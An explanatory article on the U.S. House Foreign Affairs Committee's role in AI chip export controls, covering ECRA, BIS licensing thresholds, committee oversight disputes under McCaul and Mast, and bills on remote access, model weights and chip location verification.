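# The House Foreign Affairs Committee and AI chip export controls

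## The committee's legal power over chip exports

The House Foreign Affairs Committee is the standing committee of the U.S. House of Representatives responsible for legislation on foreign relations and, since 1975, export controls. The Commerce Department began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and much of the committee's work on export controls since then has concerned which chips American companies, above all Nvidia, may sell abroad. The committee took up chip bills under two Republican chairs, Michael McCaul of Texas and Brian Mast of Florida. In December 2026, members of Congress were attaching some of those bills to the annual defense bill, and Gregory Meeks of New York, the committee's senior Democrat, was about to become chair.

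The committee influences chip exports by writing the statute under which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acts and by demanding to see what BIS has done. BIS, not the committee, decides which shipments may leave the country. It is the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls on civilian and "dual-use" goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military or similar uses. A company that wants to send an item on BIS's control list to a restricted destination must first get an export license, which is government permission to ship that item to a given buyer or country. BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organizations to which exports need a license. Other departments, including Defense, State and Energy, take part in licensing decisions, and BIS can attach conditions to a license or revoke it later.

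### Two committees for one subject

Rule X of the *Rules of the House of Representatives* gives the House Foreign Affairs Committee jurisdiction over export controls. The House banking committee had that jurisdiction until a reorganization took effect on January 3, 1975. The Senate still assigns export controls to its Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs, under Rule XXV of the *Standing Rules of the Senate*. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee, the House committee's counterpart, has no jurisdiction over them.

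A chip export bill normally has to get through both the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee, which have different concerns. The Speaker of the House refers the bill to Foreign Affairs, and sometimes to a second House committee. The Foreign Affairs chair decides whether to schedule a markup, the meeting at which members amend the bill and vote on it. If the committee reports the bill, the House often takes it up under "suspension of the rules", a procedure that limits debate, bars floor amendments and requires a two-thirds vote. The bill then goes to Senate Banking, whose chair also decides whether to hold a markup. A Senate leader can try to bring the bill to the floor without the committee, but a single senator's objection can force days of procedure and a 60-vote requirement. Both houses must pass the same text before the president can sign or veto it, and a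 bill they have not both passed by the end of the two-year Congress dies.

Even a large House majority cannot overcome this limit. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries’ Remote Access* (2026), but the vote only sent the bill to the Senate Banking Committee.

Supporters of an export-control bill that would never get its own time on the Senate floor usually try to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill. The House and Senate Armed Services Committees write the NDAA, and Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, so its managers can count on a final vote and a signature. The export-control provision can be added as an amendment or as part of the final text that House and Senate negotiators agree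 on. The Senate Banking Committee still has a say, because negotiators customarily ask the committees with jurisdiction whether they accept a provision, and a chair who objects can often get it removed. Negotiators can also drop a provision without a recorded vote, which makes the process fast but hard to follow from outside.

Some export-control measures pass as standalone bills. In August 2025, Congress enacted a law that requires the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to report on its licensing. The law did not change BIS's power to grant or refuse a license.

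The House also has a Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which investigates American competition with the party and has a strong interest in chips. Under the House rules package for the Congress that began in January 2025, its task was "investigating and submitting policy recommendations" (quoted in Livesay, 2025, *House rules package to renew China select committee*). It holds hearings and publishes findings, and its *Rules of the Select Committee* provide for subpoenas. It cannot report a bill to the House. Its members can introduce bills as individual representatives, but the Speaker refers bills on export controls to the Foreign Affairs Committee.

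### The Export Control Reform Act

The statute behind BIS's export controls began in the committee. Its predecessor, the Export Administration Act of 1979, lapsed in 2001, and for 17 years presidents used emergency powers to keep the Commerce Department's regulations in force. Several attempts to replace the act failed. On February 15, 2018, the committee's chair, Ed Royce, a California Republican, and its senior Democrat, Eliot Engel of New York, introduced H.R. 5040, the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), to create what the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *H.R. 5040 Section by Section* (2018) called "a permanent statutory basis" for the controls. China was already the main concern. Crowell & Moring's *America First Moves to Export Controls* (2018) described the bill as aimed chiefly at keeping "emerging critical technologies" from American adversaries, and linked its chances of passing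 to a parallel effort to tighten the review of foreign investment.

The committee marked up H.R. 5040 on April 17, 2018, and approved it by unanimous consent. LegiScan's *Export Control Reform Act of 2018* (2018) shows no House vote after that. H.R. 5040 died as a separate bill, but its substance became law on August 13, 2018, in the NDAA for fiscal year 2019, under the same title as the foreign-investment reform. The bill had the support of both party leaders on the committee and no recorded opposition at markup, yet it still needed the defense bill to become law.

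ECRA, as codified in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2021), directs the president to control the export of items, their "reexport" from one foreign country to another, and their "in-country transfer", a change of end use or end user within the same foreign country. The secretary of commerce keeps lists of controlled items and of foreign persons who pose a threat, and requires licenses. The act sets no performance limit for chips and does not mention any company's products. Its opening statement of policy contains support for both sides of the later disputes. It calls for controls that preserve American military superiority, but only "to the extent necessary" and after full consideration of the economic cost. It also states that controls the United States imposes alone on goods widely available elsewhere tend to be less effective.

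The executive branch has broad discretion over export controls. ECRA exempts BIS from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on federal rulemaking, so BIS can issue a rule without first taking public comment, and companies have little room to challenge it in court. The president must notify the committee and the Senate Banking Committee in advance of any proposed change to the regulations and explain the reasons, but neither committee can stop the change. For a chip restriction to survive a change of policy, the committee has to get it written into statute.

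### What the committee may see, and what it may publish

License files contain commercial secrets, including who wants to buy which product, how many and for what purpose. ECRA's confidentiality clause, subsection (h) of the U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement*, bars public disclosure of license applications, licensing decisions and evidence from investigations, including through freedom-of-information requests. The secretary of commerce may release such material after determining that release is in the national interest.

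BIS must give any information it has obtained under the act, including license applications, to a congressional committee "of appropriate jurisdiction" if either the chair or the ranking minority member asks for it. The minority party can therefore obtain licensing records even though it cannot schedule hearings or issue subpoenas.

Neither the committee nor any member may disclose information that a company submitted in confidence "unless the full committee determines" that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. Neither the chair alone nor a subcommittee can make that determination. The clause does not specify how the full committee must decide, though committees ordinarily decide by majority vote, and it sets no penalty of its own for a breach. This provision bears on Mast's publication of license data in the second half of 2026.

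The law of August 2025 requires BIS to report regularly to the committee and the Senate Banking Committee on license applications concerning organizations in arms-embargoed countries that are already on the Entity List or BIS's separate list of military end users. Under the amended U.S. Code's *§ 4815. Licensing*, the report must give the applicant, the item, the end user and its location, the approximate value and the decision for each application. It must also cover BIS's checks on how buyers use the goods. The requirement doesn't cover a large Chinese internet company on neither list, so the committee still depends on a request from its chair or ranking member to learn about chip sales to such a company.

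### Which chips need a license

BIS issued the first AI chip controls in October 2022. The rule covered a chip only if it met a threshold for computing power and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for the Chinese market that kept the computing power but had slower connections. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection speed threshold and relied on computing power, both in total and relative to chip area.

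Total processing performance (TPP) measures a chip's power. It is the number of operations the chip does per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. A chip can generally do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so multiplying by bit length gives roughly the same score whichever format the manufacturer advertises. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a license for export to China.

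Two Nvidia chips dominate the later disputes. The H200 is an older top-end model, and the H20 is a weaker one that Nvidia built for China after the 2023 rule. For 8-bit operations the arithmetic runs:

| Chip | Trillions of operations per second | Bit length | TPP | Share of the 4,800 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 1,979 | 8 | about 15,800 | 3.3 times |
| H20 | 296 | 8 | about 2,400 | just under half |

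Nvidia's design kept the H20 below every threshold in the 2023 rule. The rule also covered a lower tier of chips, starting at a TPP of 2,400 for chips of moderate density and 1,600 for denser ones, where density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. The H20's unrounded TPP is 2,368, just under the first cutoff. Its area is about 814 square millimeters, so its density is about 2.9, below the 3.2 at which the rule would have covered a chip with that TPP.

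TPP does not measure memory bandwidth, which often matters more than arithmetic speed for running a trained AI model. The H20 can move about 4 terabytes per second to and from its memory, compared with 4.8 for the H200. The H20 can therefore be much more than a sixth as useful as the H200 despite having less than a sixth of its TPP, which is one reason the low score did not end the debate over the H20.

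The license requirement depends on where the buyer is headquartered as well as where the chips are going. Since November 17, 2023, it has applied to companies headquartered in China, another arms-embargoed country, or Macau, and to their subsidiaries anywhere. BIS confirmed on May 31, 2026, that it still applied, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

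A seller must apply for a license to export a chip that crosses the threshold, but BIS decides separately how to treat applications and can change that policy without Congress. Until January 2026, it presumed that it would refuse licenses for chips of the H200's class to China. It then changed the policy, although the H200's TPP stayed the same. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) describes the new policy, a case-by-case review for sellers that meet conditions such as outside testing and sufficient supply in the United States.

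### Chips that stay where they are

A Chinese company can use a chip it doesn't possess by renting time on it over the internet, for example in a Malaysian data center. This arrangement is known as remote access. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimates that the rentals reported at the time would raise China's total access to advanced AI computing by about 60 percent in 2026.

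Whether ECRA covers such rentals depends on how it defines "export" and "item". An export includes "the shipment or transmission of the item out of the United States", and an item is a commodity, software or technology. When a customer in Shanghai sends a job to a server in Johor, the chip does not move, and computing time does not fit easily into any of those categories. BIS concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its regulations, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

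The case for a broader reading rests on control of the chip instead of the service. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can refuse to license a chip because of what the buyer will do with it, and ECRA counts a change of end use or end user abroad as a transfer. BIS applied this reasoning in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), effective November 19. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go into a data center supplying significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. A data center that starts serving such customers after the chips arrive also needs a license. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H200s. BIS called the control "a logical extension of existing controls".

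Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) called BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "significant but contestable". The statute also leaves a gap in this approach. If a Chinese customer rents a chip in a Virginia data center, there is no export, because the chip has never left the country, and no in-country transfer, because ECRA's definition of that term applies only to foreign countries. The Remote Access Security Act would address the problem by adding remote access to the activities that ECRA lets BIS control.

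## The committee under Michael McCaul, 2023–2024

When Michael McCaul became chair in January 2023, BIS had still not fully answered a request he had made in November 2020 as the committee's ranking member. He had asked for every licensing decision on Chinese companies on the Entity List, with regular updates. In May 2021, BIS sent a partial set covering only Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics company, and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker. The next set arrived on January 31, 2023, more than 18 months later, as the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) described in the report that resulted from the dispute.

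By then McCaul had opened a 90-day review of BIS. C4ISRNET (2023) reported that committee staff were considering changes ranging from public reporting on licenses to moving BIS into the Pentagon. The review took most of the year, and McCaul published its results on December 7, 2023.

### The argument over approval rates

McCaul released the first new licensing figures on February 28, 2023, the day Alan Estevez, the under secretary of commerce who headed BIS, testified before the committee. They showed that BIS had approved licenses worth more than $23 billion for Chinese companies on the Entity List between January and March 2022 and denied 8 percent of the applications. Gregory Meeks supported publication, according to the committee's *BIS Approved More than $23B of Tech Licenses to Blacklisted Companies*. Figures the committee released in October 2021 had shown approvals worth $60 billion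 for Huawei and $40 billion for SMIC over six months.

McCaul asked Estevez how these approvals fitted his statement that BIS was doing everything in its power to keep sensitive technology from China's military. Estevez replied that the Entity List "is not a blanket embargo", according to the committee transcript. Each listed company has its own licensing policy, and Huawei's, inherited from the first Trump administration, allowed items below 5G. Estevez said that policy was under assessment. His written testimony gave a less lopsided figure for China as a whole. In fiscal 2022, the government approved 69.9 percent of applications involving China and denied or returned the rest (Shepardson, 2023). McCaul's 8 percent counted only denials, not applications that BIS returned without a decision.

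The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out its objections in *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023). Because BIS publishes its policy for each listed company, exporters mostly apply when they expect approval, which raises the approval rate. A listed company may be only an intermediary in the sale. A license usually lasts four years, its value is the exporter's estimate, and many exporters never use the full amount. Most of the approvals were for "EAR99" items, goods that BIS regulates but has not placed on its control list.

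A figure in McCaul's own report supports part of this rebuttal. American companies shipped only $1.5 billion of controlled goods to China under license in 2021, about 1 percent of American exports there, so tens of billions of dollars in approvals could not have represented a comparable flow of controlled technology. McCaul had a good answer on EAR99, though. Before October 2022, BIS had no export controls on sales to China of graphics processors, the type of chip on which most AI models run. An item's absence from the control list therefore did not show that it was harmless.

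The dispute continued until BIS released a longer series of licensing data in July 2024. From 2018 through 2023, it had reviewed 3,934 applications involving listed Chinese companies and approved 2,641 of them, about two-thirds. The approved licenses were worth about $335 billion, well under half of the total value, and those it denied, revoked or returned were worth $545 billion, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Releases Licensing Data, Says It Revoked 8 Huawei-Related Licenses This Year* (2024). BIS said some of the Huawei approvals were for exercise equipment and office furniture.

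### What the review recommended

McCaul chiefly recommended a policy of denial for all exports to China of items controlled for national security reasons. He argued that officials should presume every Chinese buyer would divert technology to military or surveillance uses, because China's policy of "military-civil fusion" lets the armed forces draw on private companies. On-site checks offered little reassurance, because a 2004 agreement required China's consent to each one and American officials carried out an average of only 55 a year between 2016 and 2021, against roughly 4,000 active licenses.

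He also wanted to weaken the Commerce Department's control over disputed licenses. When the departments that review an application disagree, it goes to an interagency Operating Committee, whose chair, a BIS official, normally decides alone. Another department can appeal within five days. In fiscal 2019 the Operating Committee made 179 decisions without consensus, and the chair overruled the majority in 23 of them. McCaul recommended deciding every case by majority vote. The change would have affected few licenses directly, since less than 1 percent of applications reached the Operating Committee in fiscal 2021. But former officials told the House committee's staff that BIS put trade promotion ahead of security long before a case reached that stage.

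Other recommendations would have extended an Entity List designation to a company's whole corporate network, required licenses for cloud services, and defined "presumption of denial" as refusal in essentially every case. McCaul also wanted regular reports to Congress on licenses for listed companies, which the August 2025 law required.

BIS gave its most detailed reply five days after the report appeared, when Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary in charge of licensing, testified before the committee's oversight subcommittee, chaired by Brian Mast. She said that BIS and the other departments had reviewed 5,064 applications for China in 2022 and denied or returned about 26 percent (Kendler 2023, *Statement of Thea D. Rozman Kendler*). Each took about 90 days, twice as long as applications for other countries. She defended a "scalpel approach" that restricted key technologies and left ordinary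 trade alone. McCaul's policy of denial would have abandoned that approach for the whole national security portion of the control list, so better data could not have settled their disagreement.

Meeks had suggested at the February hearing that BIS needed more resources for the work Congress was giving it. McCaul thought BIS had used its existing resources poorly, and proposed letting it charge fees on some licenses. In March 2024 Estevez told the committee that BIS's budget for its core export control work had not grown since 2010 after inflation, and that his staff were pulling the data for congressional requests by hand, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China's SMIC 'Potentially' Violated US Export Controls, BIS Leader Says* (2024). That explains some of the delay McCaul complained of, but probably not all 18 months.

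### The Mate 60 Pro

Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro on August 29, 2023, while the review was under way. The phone contained a 7-nanometer processor made by SMIC. Nanometer figures refer to generations of manufacturing technology, and lower numbers mean denser and usually faster chips. BIS's 2022 rule had aimed to stop Chinese factories from making advanced processors at 14 nanometers or below. Because American equipment and software are used throughout the chip industry, committee members suspected that SMIC had broken export rules to make the processor.

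On September 14, McCaul and nine other Republicans, including the chairs of three other House committees, sent Estevez seven demands. They wanted BIS to revoke every license for Huawei and SMIC and refuse new ones for all items under its jurisdiction. They also called for "full blocking sanctions", which would cut the two companies off from the American financial system, and for criminal charges against their executives. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Leads House Chairs Urging Action Against Huawei and SMIC* (2023) lists all seven.

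Three weeks later McCaul and Gallagher (2023) took the complaint to Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security advisor, bypassing Estevez. Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, chaired the Select Committee on China. The two chairs blamed the officials who wrote the rules and judged the licenses, rather than export controls themselves. They repeated the call for sanctions and asked the administration to update the October 2022 chip rule and require licenses for cloud computing. They also wanted BIS to enforce its own 60-day deadline for moving companies that escape end-use checks onto the Entity List.

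BIS issued the updated rule on October 17, eleven days after the letter, which was too short a time to have written it. McCaul had already asked for an update in July, when chip executives were coming to Washington to lobby for weaker controls. Along with the new chip thresholds and the license requirement for overseas subsidiaries, BIS added 13 Chinese entities involved in advanced chips to the Entity List. It only invited public comment on cloud computing, according to its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). The committee took up cloud computing in its 2024 version of the Remote Access Security Act.

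McCaul welcomed the rule, saying in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Statement on Commerce's Updated Rules on AI Chip Exports* (2023) that it would "move the ball forward" but that the government now had to watch for workarounds. The rule did not do what he wanted on Huawei and SMIC. BIS revoked eight Huawei-related licenses in the first half of 2024, which fell far short of a complete cutoff.

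The phone also undercut some of BIS's evidence that its controls were working. In her December testimony, Kendler noted that SMIC had removed 14-nanometer manufacturing from the list of services on its website. By then the phone, with its 7-nanometer SMIC processor, had been on sale for more than three months. When McCaul asked Estevez in March 2024 whether SMIC had violated the rules, he answered, "Potentially, yes," but would not say whether BIS was investigating. Estevez argued that SMIC was producing few usable chips per batch, at a cost no commercial company could sustain, and that its tools, acquired before the October 2023 update, would deteriorate. McCaul was not persuaded and later wrote to BIS asking it to begin end-use checks at every SMIC plant in China.

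### Dutch and Japanese equipment

Some of SMIC's tools came from outside the United States. The Dutch company ASML dominates the market for lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, and Japanese companies make much of the other equipment in a chip factory. An American ban could therefore cause American toolmakers to lose their Chinese customers without stopping the factories.

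In January 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to align their controls on advanced chipmaking equipment. Estevez declined to discuss the talks in open session at the February hearing and offered members a confidential briefing. Japan began requiring licenses for 23 types of equipment in July. The Dutch requirement for ASML's more advanced immersion lithography machines took effect on September 1, three days after the Mate 60 Pro went on sale. SMIC had already been buying foreign tools for years.

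McCaul urged the administration to seek agreements smaller than the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which allies would adopt the same legal requirements. Wassenaar, the existing forum, has 42 members, including Russia, and any one of them can block a new control. Even when the members agree on a list, each government sets its own licensing policy, so one may allow a sale that another would refuse. As a model, McCaul pointed to CoCom, the Cold War committee whose members could veto one another's sales to the Soviet Union.

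The House committee could not legislate for the Netherlands or Japan, but it could press BIS to use the foreign direct product rule, which extends American license requirements to certain goods made abroad with American technology. In their September 2023 letter, McCaul and his colleagues asked for the rule to be applied to SMIC and all its subsidiaries. Using the rule against allied companies risks losing the cooperation that Estevez and Kendler considered essential, and the MATCH Act later raised the same trade-off.

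### Microsoft and G42

On April 15, 2024, Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates with a history of business with China. G42's chairman was Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the country's national security advisor. In a July 10 letter to Sullivan, McCaul and John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who had succeeded Gallagher, called the deal possibly one of the most consequential American technology investments in the Middle East in decades (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2024).

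They wanted an intelligence briefing before a second phase in which Microsoft would transfer restricted chips and "model weights", The Japan Times (2024) reported, but they did not ask the administration to block the partnership. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers. The administration allowed the partnership to proceed, and by December 2024 it had approved chips for a data center in the Emirates that Microsoft would operate itself, on the condition that Microsoft keep out people from arms-embargoed countries. BIS clearly had the power to impose such terms on the chips, but it was less certain that it had the same power over the weights.

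### The ENFORCE Act

On May 8, 2024, McCaul introduced H.R. 8315, the Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports Act, or ENFORCE Act. Its original sponsors were two Republicans and two Democrats. The Bureau of Industry and Security could stop a company from exporting the chips used to train an advanced AI model, but McCaul argued that it lacked clear authority to stop the export of the model itself.

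The gap came from two exemptions. A model's weights can plausibly count as software or technology under ECRA's definition of an item. But ECRA carries over an exemption for "informational materials", such as books and films, from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main American sanctions law. BIS's regulations separately exclude most published software. A developer who posted weights online for anyone to download could invoke both.

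The bill would have changed the law in three ways. First, it would have created a category of "covered" AI systems. As introduced, it gave an interim definition based on dangerous abilities, such as substantially helping people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and left BIS to write a lasting one. Second, it would have let BIS require a license to export a covered system, despite the exemption for informational materials. Third, it would have extended BIS's authority to the activities of Americans who help foreigners develop such systems. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024) emphasized that BIS would not have had to use any of these powers.

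Developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, saw the second step as a threat. They cannot tell who downloads the weights or recall the copies, whereas a company that sells access to a model through its own servers can screen customers and close accounts. A license requirement would in practice ban open developers from publishing weights, even for American users, and the possibility of such a requirement could discourage investment in open models. Supporters of the bill could answer that a dangerous model is hard to control precisely because its copies cannot be recalled.

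McCaul told the committee that the bill would let BIS write rules for closed systems "without stifling U.S. innovation or affecting open-source models", MeriTalk reported. This assurance was limited because BIS would write the definition and a later administration could change it.

The committee amended the bill and approved it by 43 to 3 on May 22, 2024. LegiScan's *US HB8315* (2024) lists both Mast and Meeks as cosponsors. The House never voted on the bill, and it died when that Congress ended in January 2025. In the Biden administration's last days, BIS used ECRA as it stood to control the weights of the most powerful closed models, but exempted open ones. The BIS rule suggests that the gap McCaul had identified existed mainly for open models, which he said he did not intend to reach. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

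### Limits on American investment

Export controls also do not stop an American fund from financing a Chinese chip company. In November 2023 McCaul and Meeks introduced H.R. 6349, the Preventing Adversaries from Developing Critical Capabilities Act, to restrict American investment in sensitive Chinese industries such as AI and quantum computing. The limits would have applied to whole sectors, including companies the government had not named.

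The House Financial Services Committee, which has jurisdiction over investment and financial sanctions, preferred a list. Its chair, Patrick McHenry of North Carolina, wanted the Treasury Department to sanction individual Chinese companies. Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican who sat on both committees, argued that investors needed to know what was "red light and what is green light". McCaul objected that a sanctioned company could change its name overnight. At the March 2024 hearing, Estevez sided with McCaul. He called the sector approach "way more effective" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman McCaul Delivers Remarks at Hearing on Countering China*, 2024) and compared sanctioning individual companies to whack-a-mole. Pressed by members, he added that Congress could probably combine the two approaches.

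The disagreement among House Republicans kept investment limits out of law for two years. In July 2023 the Senate voted 91 to 6 to require investors to notify the government, but negotiators dropped the requirement from that year's NDAA after McHenry objected. President Biden ordered sector-based limits on his own authority in August 2023. The Treasury's rules for chips, AI and quantum technology took effect in January 2025, but a later president could have revoked them. Congressional leaders put a statutory version into a spending bill in December 2024, then removed it when Donald Trump and Elon Musk attacked the bill as a whole.

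Congress finally enacted the limits in the NDAA for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed on December 18, 2025. The provision, the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, combined the two approaches, much as Estevez had suggested. It lets the Treasury prohibit or require notice of investments in five fields: AI, advanced chips, quantum technology, supercomputing and hypersonic systems. It also authorizes sanctions on individual Chinese companies. The act kept McCaul's sector-wide principle, but the Treasury runs the program, and Congress placed the act's main provisions in the Defense Production Act, which is under the jurisdiction of the Financial Services Committee. The Treasury has 450 days from enactment, until March 2027, to issue the regulations.

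## Brian Mast and the chip bills, January 2025 to June 2026

Brian Mast, an Army veteran, became chair in January 2025, the month BIS published its broadest chip rule. The AI diffusion rule sorted countries into three groups and capped the number of advanced chips that most of them could buy. It also controlled model weights. The Trump administration announced the end of the rule on May 13, 2025, the day Trump began a Gulf tour in Saudi Arabia. A preliminary agreement from that trip could let the United Arab Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. In November the Commerce Department approved a first installment for the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain, of up to 35,000 chips each from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H200.

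The administration banned sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and said in July that it would allow them again. In December it went further and approved sales of the H200, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the government (Khawam, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, 2026). Because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, the administration collects its share as a tariff when the chips pass through the United States on their way to China. Critics still question whether this is legal.

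Mast opposed the H200 decision but criticized David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, rather than Trump. He wrote that Sacks could advise the president to sell the chips, but "I advise the opposite", according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Democrats blamed Trump. During a House debate in January 2026, Gabe Amo of Rhode Island accused him of loosening controls on chip exports to the Gulf to enrich himself and his friends. Gregory Meeks introduced a bill to prohibit sales of the H200 and stronger chips to China. On December 18, 2025, Mast introduced a bill that would let Congress review H200 sales. The committee marked up Mast's bill within five weeks but never marked up Meeks's.

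### How much China could make for itself

In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who headed BIS, told the committee's South and Central Asia subcommittee that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year. He expected most or all of them to go to Chinese companies. He also warned members against complacency, because China was spending heavily to make more and better chips.

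The figure mattered because Nvidia and the White House defended sales to China as a way to hold back Huawei. Sacks argued that Chinese AI systems should run on American chips, which would give the United States leverage, and that strict controls had given Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, a protected market. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure for much the same reason. But if Chinese factories cannot meet demand, American chips add to China's supply more than they displace Chinese ones. BIS's January 2026 rule capped H200 shipments to China at half of the chip's American sales. Khawam puts that cap at nearly 900,000 chips, with about twice the computing power that Chinese factories were expected to produce in 2026. Sales up to the cap would roughly triple China's new supply for the year.

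Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, argued for tighter controls before the full committee. He quoted a Chinese scientist who thought the gap with the United States "may not be narrowing" and might even be widening. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wanted to ban all AI chip exports to China because he thought no permissive policy could be enforced. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security found that sellers would struggle to verify the promises about their customers that the January rule required, because chips can change hands once inside China.

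Beijing's conduct does not fully support either side's argument. It told Chinese companies not to buy the H20 and then to pause orders for the H200, which suggests that it will protect its own chipmakers whether or not Washington allows sales. Some analysts think it paused the orders to bargain for better chips. Under either explanation, Beijing's conduct weakens the claim that sales would make China give up on Huawei.

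### The loss of the GAIN AI Act

Supporters of tighter controls first tried to pass them through the annual defense bill. In October 2025, the Senate included the GAIN AI Act in its version of the NDAA for fiscal 2026. The act would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China or another country of concern. The president could still have approved a sale once American buyers had been given the chance to buy. Amazon and Microsoft, which were competing for the same chips, supported the act.

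Nvidia replied that it never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones, and that the bill therefore addressed a shortage that did not exist. Huang lobbied against it in Washington in early December, and the White House also opposed it. Although it had supporters in both parties, negotiators left it out of the final text of the defense bill. Trump announced the H200 decision a day after they published that text. Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on the day Trump signed the defense bill.

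### The Remote Access Security Act

Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, sponsored the Remote Access Security Act, H.R. 2683. The House had passed an earlier version, H.R. 8152, in September 2024, but the Senate did not act on it. H.R. 2683 adds "remote access" to the activities that the Bureau of Industry and Security can control under the Export Control Reform Act. The Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than the item's location, if the secretary of commerce determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

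Because the definition depends on who and where the user is, it covers a Chinese company renting chips in Virginia or Malaysia. The bill extends ECRA's penalties to companies that provide the access, so BIS could act against the cloud company as well as its customer. BIS would have to write any license requirement, because the bill does not impose one. BIS would have to keep the committee and Senate Banking informed while doing so, but would not need their approval.

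The committee approved HR 2683 by 51 to 0. Bill Huizenga, the Michigan Republican who chaired the South and Central Asia subcommittee, had discussed rented computing at a hearing in November 2025. He told the House, "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." No one spoke against the bill in about 14 minutes of debate. All 22 members who voted no were Republicans, according to *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026) on the specialist blog Chemical Facility Security News.

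The strongest objection to the text is that it is too broad. It applies to any "foreign person" and lists no countries, though Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, told the House that the definition covered users from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It also counts negligent as well as deliberate access, so a cloud company could face penalties for failing to notice who was behind an account in an allied country. The safeguards are the secretary's finding of serious risk and a clause that keeps prosecutors from relying on the new definition to prove a less culpable state of mind in criminal cases. Whether they are enough depends on the rule BIS would write.

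China hawks saw little reason to wait. FDD Action, the lobbying arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, called rented computing "a dangerous loophole" in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). In June 2026, John Moolenaar and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, proposed a narrower bill. It would require American cloud companies to check whether certain foreign customers were using data centers in the United States to train AI models, according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026).

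### The Chip Security Act

Export licenses do little if buyers can divert the chips, which means moving them to a buyer or country for which they were not licensed, including by smuggling. In 2025, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because people outside the trade know little about it. The estimate covers all routes, and Malaysia and Singapore were among the main suspected ones.

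Prosecutions give firmer evidence of smuggling methods. In one case, the defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with dummy servers and used hair dryers to move labels between machines, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*. In another, prosecutors accused three people of plotting to send China 600 Nvidia chips worth $170 million, or about $283,000 each, which is closer to the price of an eight-chip server than of a single chip. A week before the committee's markup, prosecutors also charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers.

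Huizenga and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist, led the *Chip Security Act*, H.R. 3447. The original text (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification, a technical check that an exported chip is still where its buyer said it would be. Exporters would also have had to report credible signs of diversion or tampering.

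One way to verify a chip's location is to measure delay. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key held in its hardware and sends it back. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip allows at most 100 kilometers of distance. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is therefore no more than 500 kilometers away. It could be in Malaysia but not in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometers away, because a reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds. A smuggler can make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it look closer without copying the key. The check shows only the chip's rough region and cannot identify who is renting it over the internet.

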